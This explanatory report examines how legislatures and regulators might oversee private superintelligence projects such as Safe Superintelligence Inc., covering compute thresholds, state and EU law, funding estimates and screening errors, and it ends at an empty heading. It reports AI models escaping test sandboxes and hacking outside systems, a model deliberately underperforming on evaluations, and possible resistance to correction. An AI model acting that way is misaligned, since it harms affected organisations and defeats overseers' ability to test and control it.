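# How legislators and regulators can scrutinise, license or fund private superintelligence projects

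## Superintelligence projects and the public bodies that can act on them

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform humans at most intellectual tasks. Several private companies say they intend to build it, and investors have given them billions of dollars, in some cases before the company had anything to sell. A legislature can investigate such a company, make it report its plans or require it to hold a licence. A regulator can test its models, fine it or order it to stop. A government may also fund some of the work. Which of these actions are possible depends on the country, the laws in force and what the project has done so far.

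Definitions of superintelligence vary, which matters when one is written into law. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word familiar, reserved it for an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026, defines it more broadly. According to the bill summary that MeriTalk (2026) reported, the term covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only equals people would therefore count, which brings the definition close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's term for AI that matches human intelligence across most tasks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are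 now in the AGI era" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). On a broad reading, the bill might already cover products on sale.

### Training runs, FLOP and frontier developers

A company produces an AI model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts a very large set of numbers (the model's weights) until the model performs well on the training data. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

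Lawmakers who want to single out the largest models usually count FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and a compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. A common threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips, running continuously at full speed, would need just under four months. The count measures the computation used to train a model, which is only loosely related to the model's abilities.

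A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google qualify under any definition. Other companies may qualify under some laws but not others, because each law sets its own test, often a compute threshold and sometimes a revenue threshold.

### Companies with revenue, laboratories without products, and government programmes

The largest superintelligence projects belong to companies that already sell AI. Meta has named a research unit Superintelligence Labs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, refers to the companies' "$10 trillion mission to create superintelligence" in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI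 deploys at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #190*.

Outsiders can learn about companies of this size by trying the models they release and by hearing from customers who complain when something goes wrong. Companies that sell shares to the public must also describe their risks to investors. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors.

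Laboratories without a product leave much less to examine. The press calls recent research start-ups "neolabs". Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 such companies, founded over two years, which together had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent (at most ten companies) had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published any code. The label is loose, and a neolab counts as a superintelligence project only if it says it wants to build superintelligence. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, which raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, already offers a tool for customising models, and its declared purpose is AI that extends human will and judgement.

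Some policymakers and researchers have also proposed programmes that a government would lead and pay for. Such programmes raise questions about public spending more than about oversight of private firms.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is the clearest example of a project that investors have funded based on its stated plans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. Gross, its first chief executive, left in 2025 to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and Sutskever now runs the company with Levy.

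Safe Superintelligence (SSI) says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It plans to make its systems more capable as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. SSI has offices in Palo Alto, California, and in Tel Aviv, so some of its staff work outside American territory. It had hired more than 50 people by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The company says its business model protects the work from short-term commercial pressure, but the same article, citing only unattributed estimates, says that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

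Most figures for SSI's funding come from journalists and data firms. The company raised its first $1 billion within four months of launch. By April 2025 Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested, and unnamed sources had told Reuters that SSI was valued at $32 billion (reported in MT Newswires' *Market Chatter*, 2025). On 27 July 2026 SSI and Nvidia announced a partnership and a further investment. Nvidia (2026) called the investment "substantial" but did not give a sum. The Reuters reporter Seetharaman put it at $5 billion in equity, citing a person briefed on the deal, and wrote that the companies had reached agreement within weeks.

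Reported totals differ slightly. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives more than $7 billion, citing the data firm PitchBook, and Globes gives $7 billion. The Economist's figure, in Singh's article, is $8 billion. The $32 billion valuation is still quoted, but it predates Nvidia's latest investment by more than a year and is a poor guide to the price Nvidia paid. Without that price, outsiders cannot work out how much of SSI Nvidia owns.

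SSI has been more open about what the money is for. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes a company post saying the investment would let SSI multiply its computing power by ten within 12 months, or by about July 2027. It will do this with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI hardware. SSI has not disclosed its starting computing power, so outsiders cannot convert "tenfold" into FLOP or tell when the company might cross a legal threshold.

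Nvidia said it had invested in SSI after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) treated the deal as a public validation of the secretive start-up. That validation is limited because Nvidia also stands to sell SSI the hardware.

It is unclear whether SSI has a working model. SiliconANGLE wrote in July that SSI had released no notable models or research papers. Globes reported that in late August Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first language model by early the following week. The established press has not reported a launch since, and Singh's account from October describes SSI only by its funding and stated objective. A private trial with selected users is possible, and Globes repeated rumours of one.

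Globes also reported unconfirmed speculation that SSI has found a way for a model to keep changing its weights while people use it. If true, this would cause trouble for any law that measures a single training run with a clear end, because the model would keep learning after the measurement ended.

### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 suggested that a laboratory can affect more than its investors before it releases anything. In late July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; it later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.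 Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test set-up gave it internet access. All of this happened during testing, so a law that takes effect only when a company sells or releases a model would have come too late. MeriTalk reported that Sanders' office cited the incidents as the reason for his bill. They are also a reason for much of the other legislation now before Congress, particularly the proposals to make companies report such events.

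### Who holds which power

In the United States, Congress writes federal law and controls federal spending. Its committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, legally binding orders to testify or hand over documents. Both chambers must pass the same text for a bill to become law. If the president vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto.

The president directs the federal agencies within the limits of existing law and can bargain with companies. In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies largely on steps such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The Associated Press does not list Safe Superintelligence (SSI) among the signatories.

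Agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. The Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive business practices and unfair competition. The Securities and Exchange Commission polices fraud in the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and can act quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim rule targeting a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put seven Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. Neither step needed a vote in Congress. No agency has a comparable general power over the training of AI models inside the United States.

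States can pass their own AI laws unless Congress overrides them, which is called preemption. State attorneys general can investigate companies under state law, and some have done so without waiting for the federal government. Alabama opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach about a month after the company disclosed it, alleging a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards.

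Courts decide whether a legislature, an agency or a state has gone beyond its powers, and they enforce subpoenas and penalties. They cannot start an inquiry themselves. Someone has to bring them a case, usually a company challenging an order or a government seeking to enforce one.

In the European Union, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopt them. Unlike the United States, the EU has a general statute on AI, the AI Act of 2024. The Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, and the Court of Justice makes the final rulings on how to interpret it. Most of the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so little of the Act applies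 to SSI while it releases nothing there.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent statute. Its regulators apply existing law to AI companies. For example, the Competition and Markets Authority examines mergers, and the Information Commissioner's Office regulates the use of personal data. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it depends on developers agreeing to give it access. Parliament could change this more easily than Congress, because a British government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons and does not face a presidential veto.

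### The position in December 2026

No federal statute in the United States requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. The Associated Press reports that the leading ideas in Congress are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, and that some members want companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems. It found no clear consensus on which of these could reach final legislation. Members also have not agreed on preemption of state laws or on whether to create a new Senate committee for AI.

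Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November and will take control in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker of the House. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, so more state officials may open cases of their own.

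These majorities are large, but Democrats would still need Republican votes to pass a contested AI law. Most bills require 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have on that count, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, though some Republicans have joined proposals to slow AI development.

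The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. To continue, a sponsor must reintroduce the bill in the 120th Congress, where it gets a new number and starts again in committee. This applies to Sanders' ban and to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI safety that Representative Lori Trahan was already rewriting in November and may advance without her Republican co-author. The pending bills are therefore best read as drafts of what members may propose in 2027.

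The annual defence bill is one way to get around the deadline, because Congress aims to pass it before the end of the year. Members of both parties have been trying to add chip export limits to the bill, with support from the current Speaker, Mike Johnson, and from Jeffries. Those limits concern sales to China and would not require a laboratory such as SSI to report its work or seek permission for it.

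Investigations face fewer obstacles than legislation because a committee majority can call hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Incoming Democratic chairs have promised inquiries into AI companies, chips and the industry's ties to the White House, and Senate Democrats have said they will investigate Nvidia's leadership. According to reported figures, Nvidia's $5 billion is well over half of the money SSI has raised, so an inquiry into Nvidia may give Congress its first view of SSI's finances.

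## Judging whether a project's claims deserve official attention

Until a committee obtains the records of a company like SSI, officials have to judge it from outside. They need to decide whether the company could plausibly train a very capable model soon, and whether that possibility justifies spending staff time on it. They can do this without settling whether the company will build superintelligence.

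A sign helps officials judge a project only if capable projects show it more often than incapable ones. SSI's lack of a product therefore doesn't help them judge its claims. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company has said it will release nothing until it has superintelligence. Under that plan, a laboratory would have nothing to sell whether it was close to success or had achieved nothing.

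### What outsiders can observe

A laboratory's funding limits what it can buy and reflects what investors believe, but their beliefs are weak evidence about the technology. The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted 119 neolabs that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024, about four times as many companies as The Economist found. Its study, carried in Chinese by 新浪科技 as *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), compares how these companies are priced to an auction of researchers leaving large firms. Investors look at who founded the company, who will join and who will vouch for it, and strong demand in one funding round can justify a higher price in the next. Biotechnology companies also raise money for years before they sell anything, but they go through clinical trials with defined endpoints and then a regulator's review, while neolabs give outsiders only occasional signals of progress.

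Investors may also back a project that they expect to fail. SSI's last reported valuation was $32 billion, which is the value of a 3.2 per cent chance of owning a $1 trillion company, ignoring the wait and any later dilution. Its investors could therefore believe that the project has about a 97 per cent chance of ending up worthless.

Contracts for chips and electricity are better evidence, because nobody can train a large model without them. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, has agreed with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. But such an announcement describes a plan, and the chips may serve customers instead of training new models. Rented computing is also easy to miss. SSI relied mainly on Google's TPU chips before its deal with Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. An official who looked for purchases of Nvidia chips,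 or for a data centre in SSI's name, would probably have missed SSI's computing.

Staff numbers are hard to check and can mislead. JNS reports that SSI had about 20 employees in early 2025 and discouraged them from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. LinkedIn listed 33 people at SSI in July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), but a month later Globes put the staff at more than 50. A small team may still have a lot of money and computing power, so its size should not reassure regulators. Dina quotes a post by SSI's co-founder Daniel Levy, who wrote that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer". Discovery Loop, the start-up of Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1.2 billion with 43 people, or about $28 million per person. Regulators can learn more from whether the staff have trained large models before. A laboratory that starts hiring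 data-centre engineers is probably preparing to train more.

Published results are the strongest sign that a project's claims deserve attention when outsiders can repeat them. In November 2026 Thinking Machines announced a model called Inkling 2 Small and reported a score of 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that the company planned to publish the model's weights after external safety testing. Once the weights were published, anyone with enough hardware could test the claim. Discovery Loop's announcement is much harder to use. UA.News' *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion* reports the company's claim that AI agents had completed more than 5,000 automated cycles of improving its models and infrastructure. The number of cycles doesn't show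 how much each one improved them.

Officials need to trace leaks to their origin. The rumours about SSI's first model in August 2026 came from a handful of people, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had access to the most important model release of the year, but he did not name the developer. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, passed on what he called unverified talk of a breakthrough in continual learning at a laboratory outside the leading group. Only Gavin Baker named SSI, and he had said at the start of the month that its model would come in August. Casado's firm and Baker's fund both own part of SSI. The rumours amounted to one investor's claim about SSI and two hints that readers connected to it, not several confirmations.

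If a project has customers, its model does something people will pay for, and officials can ask those customers what it does. Discovery Loop has begun sharing early results with a small group of companies, so officials can already ask someone other than its founders. Having no customers is weaker evidence against a project, because a laboratory can keep its best model for its own researchers.

### An estimate from funding to computation

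Money is the easiest of these signs to convert into a quantity that laws use, because computing time has a market price. The estimate needs a budget, a price for one hour of one chip, the chip's peak speed, and its utilisation, which is the share of that speed a training run achieves:

FLOP = (budget ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP a second, runs at 40 per cent utilisation and costs $2 an hour. Each chip-hour then yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If SSI spent $700 million on one run, a tenth of the $7 billion it has reportedly raised, it could buy 350 million chip-hours, enough to run about 40,000 chips for a year and perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

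The speed is about right for Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still widely rented. The utilisation is also realistic, since Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The price is too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 and that the median advertised price was $3.53, but it does not name the index behind either figure. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

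Newer chips are faster but cost more. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP a second in the same arithmetic. Its rental price was $9.52 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Chip and price | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | What $700 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chip and price | $2.00 | $139 million | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
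| H100, completed rentals | $2.74 | $190 million | 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| H100, median advertised price | $3.53 | $245 million | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| H100, Nebius on demand | $4.50 | $313 million | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| B200, November price | $9.52 | $294 million | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

At current prices the estimate falls by between a quarter and a little over half, but $700 million still buys more than 10^26 FLOP in every row. H100s would have to rent for more than $10 an hour before $700 million bought less than that. Prices can move quickly, though. H100 rents rose 35 per cent from January and B200 rents 120 per cent, according to data from Ornn cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The assumed $2 an hour was probably close to the market price at the start of the year.

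The budget is less certain than the price. 智东西, citing PitchBook, reports that SSI had raised $7 billion before Nvidia's investment. If that is right, SSI has raised about $12 billion including that investment, and a tenth of the total would buy 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP on the original assumptions. The tenth is a guess. A laboratory also pays salaries and runs many experiments that never become a finished model. thezvi notes that buying chips can be much cheaper than renting them, so a company that buys may get more compute for its money.

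An official should therefore treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is good evidence that SSI could afford a training run above 10^26 FLOP, but it does not indicate whether SSI has carried one out.

### Why a new method may need less

The estimate can also mislead by making a small budget look harmless. Sutskever believes that AI has moved from an "era of scaling", in which more data and chips were enough, to an "era of research", in which progress depends on new ideas (Exame, 2026). According to 机器之心, he considers today's models far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. He has told associates that he is climbing a "different mountain" from OpenAI.

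Learning from less text could make training much cheaper. The computation in an ordinary training run is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. A method that learned as much from a hundredth of the text, with the same number of weights, would cut a run of 10^26 FLOP to 10^24. At $2 a chip-hour, the cost would fall from $139 million to about $1.4 million, which many start-ups could pay from their first funding round. Flapping Airplanes, an American neolab, has already raised $1 billion to find ways of training and running models with less data and computation, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

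Regulators who screened projects by spending would have missed AlexNet, the image-recognition program that Ilya Sutskever built with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton in 2012. AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin after about six days of training on two gaming graphics cards.

SSI's own conduct suggests otherwise. The company wants ten times as much computation, which it would have less reason to want if its method needed little, and Sutskever told NVIDIA that his research was "worthy of scaling up". A technique that works in small experiments may also stop improving when it is scaled up. A high estimate is therefore a reason to look at a project, but a low one is not enough to dismiss a project whose staff have a record of new methods.

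### False alarms

Most ventures that promise superintelligence will probably not build it, and this limits what any screen can achieve. In an invented example, 200 ventures claim to be building superintelligence and 4 are capable of it. An official's screen correctly flags 90 per cent of the capable ventures and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others.

- Capable ventures flagged: 4 × 0.9 = 3.6
- Other ventures flagged: 196 × 0.1 = 19.6
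- Total flagged: about 23
- Share of flagged ventures that are capable: 3.6 ÷ 23.2, or about 16 per cent

The screen is accurate by most standards, yet about five of every six companies it flags are false alarms, because so few of the 200 are capable. If 20 were capable, half of the flags would be correct; if only one were, about 4 per cent would be. Nobody knows the true number, so an official cannot work out how far to trust a flag.

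First steps should therefore be small and easy to reverse. A letter with questions or a meeting with the company's technical staff takes little time or money, and the official can simply stop if the company turns out to be harmless. An order to halt work would needlessly damage some 20 companies to reach the three or four that matter. Even mild steps can do permanent harm, because an agency that collects a laboratory's research secrets and then leaks them cannot take them back.

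Applying a second screen with the same error rates to the 23 flagged ventures would leave about five, of which 62 per cent would be capable. But the two screens together would miss more capable ventures, about 0.8 of the 4 on average instead of 0.4. The second screen helps only if it relies on different evidence from the first. Funding, press attention and famous recruits all follow from the founder's reputation, so checking one after another mostly measures that reputation again. Chip contracts or a test of the model would provide new evidence.

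### The evidence dilemma and Collingridge's dilemma

After inexpensive inquiries, a government must still decide when to do more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2026). A government that acts early may adopt ineffective measures that are hard to remove, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* interprets the report as an argument that waiting for perfect evidence is not always possible.

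The problem is worse for a speculative project. Researchers can test a released model and count incidents while the government deliberates. SSI has released nothing to test, so waiting may not produce the missing evidence.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life but cannot yet foresee why they would need to. By the time the harm is obvious, the economy depends on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car had worried most about dust from untarred roads.

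Collingridge's dilemma concerns how hard a technology is to control as well as how much evidence is available. Restricting SSI would disrupt few people, because it has few employees and no customers who depend on it. Restricting Anthropic would now affect many paying businesses and, since its share sale in November 2026, public shareholders. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they can monitor and correct, and to limit the harm a mistake can do. The false-alarm calculation supports the same advice, but it concerns errors about which company matters, whereas Collingridge was concerned with errors about what the technology will do.

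He assumes that late control is difficult but possible. The people most worried about superintelligence dispute this, because a system that outperforms people at most intellectual work might also be able to resist correction.

### Forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive

How long a government can wait depends partly on when superintelligence might arrive, and forecasters disagree widely about that. In the autumn of 2026, several people close to the leading laboratories spoke of one or two years. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, described that period as "crunch time for humanity" and said this was the consensus. According to Zvi in *AI #193*, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" see AI dramatically accelerate its progress. But companies list unlikely risks in disclosures to investors to protect themselves from lawsuits,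 and faster research is not yet superintelligence. Later in November, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers could arrive within a year if trends continued, but might not.

Sutskever gave a longer range in November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person, and to become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When the researchers were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that such answers depend heavily on wording. The survey also predates most current models.

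Officials can prepare without deciding which of these dates is right. New legislation can easily take two years to pass and come into force. If superintelligence has even a 10 per cent chance of arriving within that time, a government that waits for conclusive evidence before it starts drafting accepts the same chance of being too late. Preparing now makes sense given the short forecasts, and little is wasted if they prove wrong. An expensive restriction is harder to justify, because companies could bear its cost for decades before it prevented anything if the long forecasts are right.

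### Acting early or waiting

Supporters of early action say that control will never be easier than it is now. They can also cite the testing incidents of 2026. Critics reply that nobody yet knows what to control, and that a rule written for today's training runs might not fit SSI's model at all. Official attention may also help a weak company, which could tell investors that the government takes its superintelligence claims seriously. An agency can reduce that risk by making its first inquiries in private, though this somewhat reduces public accountability.

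The argument for waiting is that most cases will resolve themselves at no public expense, as some neolabs run out of money and others release models that anyone can test. Early duties would also burden small laboratories most, because they have fewer lawyers than Google or Meta. This argument is persuasive for a company such as Thinking Machines, which already publishes models, but much weaker for SSI, whose stated plan was to release nothing before it succeeded. If SSI keeps to that plan, regulators might have no evidence for judging its claims until it has built superintelligence.

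The evidence described above is enough for an official to begin gathering information, but a measure that stops or delays work should need stronger grounds, such as a test result, or a confirmed chip contract together with signs of a working model. It helps to write down in advance which events would justify the next step, because otherwise an agency under pressure from a frightening rumour or a persuasive founder is likely to improvise. For SSI, these events would include a first release, a confirmed report that its staff use a model for their own research, and delivery of the Vera Rubin systems. Even if none of them happens, it would be sensible to reassess SSI in July 2027, when its tenfold expansion is due.

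## Deciding whether a law covers the project

Once officials decide that a project such as SSI deserves attention, they need a law that applies to it. An AI statute imposes duties only on those who meet its definitions. Legislators have mostly written these definitions with companies that already sell AI in mind, so a laboratory with billions of dollars and no product often fits them badly.

Only some of the relevant texts are in force. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are still bills. The sponsors may reuse the bills'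 definitions in the next Congress.

### What each test covers and misses

Training compute is the most common test because a company can estimate it before a run begins. It covers any laboratory that trains on a large scale, including one with no customers. But it misses a model that reaches the same ability with less computation, which Sutskever's ideas about learning might produce. A company can also deliberately stay below the threshold by stopping a run early, or by shifting computation from training to answering questions.

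The rules for counting computing therefore matter as much as the threshold. California's count includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and later added 8 × 10^25 FLOP of further training would exceed California's threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is harder to deal with. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, while California's has no explicit equivalent, according to JD Supra. New York has since adopted California's rules on which models count, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

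A revenue test is easy to check from a company's accounts, and it spares start-ups the cost of compliance. But it also exempts companies that sell nothing, including SSI. Money from investors is not revenue, so SSI could spend all of its billions on training without getting any closer to the threshold.

Research spending would be a better measure of such a laboratory, and New York briefly used a version of it. The original RAISE Act applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. At October's H100 rental prices, a single run of 10^26 FLOP would have exceeded that threshold. An amendment in 2026 replaced this test with $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The change moved a rich laboratory without sales out of the stricter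 tier. A company could avoid a spending test, however, by recording chips as capital investment instead of research, or by taking computing from an investor in exchange for shares. A drafter can close both loopholes by counting the market value of the computing used, whoever paid for it.

A law based on measured capability comes closest to what lawmakers worry about, and it would cover an efficient model that a compute test missed. But somebody has to test the model first, so the law can't apply before training, and a laboratory that admits no outsiders may escape it. Tests can also understate a model's capability. Apollo Research, a British testing group, reported in 2024 that a commercial model had deliberately underperformed in some of the group's experiments. The EU AI Act combines capability with compute. It places extra duties on companies whose models match or exceed the abilities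 of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this group. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

None of these laws applies simply because a company says it is building superintelligence. A test of stated intent would cover SSI, which says on its website that this is its only goal. But it would also cover any company that made the claim without doing the work, and a company could escape the law by rewriting its website. In the United States, a duty triggered by speech would invite a First Amendment challenge, although courts allow people's statements as evidence of their intent. California and New York use a narrower kind of intent, the amount of computation a developer intends to use, which chip orders and internal plans can prove.

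Release to the market is the easiest event for officials to observe. However, a test based on release does not cover anything that happens before it, such as the break-ins of 2026. A company can also avoid the test by keeping its models internal, as SSI plans to do.

### The wording of the laws

The texts combine these tests in different ways, and small differences in wording decide when coverage begins.

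| Text | Models | Companies | When coverage begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations | "trained or initiated the training of" such a model; large if revenue exceeds $500 million | Start of training |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | More than 10^26 operations | "has trained, or initiated the training of"; same revenue test | Start of training |
| SB 3444 (Illinois bill) | More than 10^26 operations, or compute cost above $100 million | "has trained, or initiated the training of" | Start of training |
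| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 | Providers that place a model on the EU market | Mostly at release |
| S. 2938 (federal bill) | More than 10^26 operations | "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" | "taking steps to initiate a training run" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal bill) | At least 10^25 operations for the pause; capability for the ban | Any person or entity | Before training |

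California's wording in the table comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York's from IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Both states divide companies into two groups. A frontier developer has trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold. A large frontier developer has also, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the planning and reporting duties apply to large frontier developers.

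SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the company, directly or through intermediaries. If Google split off a research unit into a wholly owned subsidiary, the subsidiary would therefore count as large from its first big training run, because Google's revenue would be added to its own. Nvidia's revenue counts towards SSI's total only if Nvidia controls SSI. At SSI's old valuation of $32 billion, a $5 billion investment would buy about 14 per cent of the company, and less at a higher valuation. A stake of that size would not normally amount to control. But SB 53 does not define control, and an investor with a small stake may hold vetoes or board seats that let it direct the company. An official should therefore ask to see the shareholder agreement as well as the list of owners.

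Because SB 53 counts revenue from the preceding year, a laboratory that released its first model in January 2027 and earned $5 billion that year would not become a large developer until January 2028. The law does not specify whether gross revenues include interest. Even if they do, $7 billion in the bank at 4 per cent would earn $280 million a year, well below the threshold.

New York's law also requires that a model be "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. SSI has no known office there, so the law may not apply to it before a release. California has a clear connection to SSI, which is based in Palo Alto.

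The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would cover a model that exceeds either 10^26 operations or a cost limit, so an expensive run could qualify with fewer operations. Developers might want to be covered, because the bill would shield them from some liability. Illinois' SB 315 is a separate bill, and meeting one bill's test does not settle whether the other applies.

The California and New York laws apply only once training has started, whereas S. 2938 could cover a company that is still preparing to train. The bill does not define which preparations count. Signing a contract for 40,000 chips for a year probably would, but hiring an engineer who may one day run those chips probably would not. A judge might borrow from the criminal law of attempt, which generally requires a substantial step towards the crime.

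The words about taking steps fit poorly with the bill's definition of an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that no such system exists until a run has passed that number. Government lawyers would reply that this reading leaves the words about taking steps with no effect, a result courts try to avoid. The state laws avoid the problem by counting the computation that a developer "intends to use". The bill also requires that the system be "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". SSI could say that a model it keeps for its own research is not in commerce, though American courts usually read that term broadly.

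The EU AI Act has the widest exemption. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, however much computation the work uses. A company that intends to release in Europe may still have to act early, because it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the figure before a large run begins.

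### A company with $7 billion and no revenue

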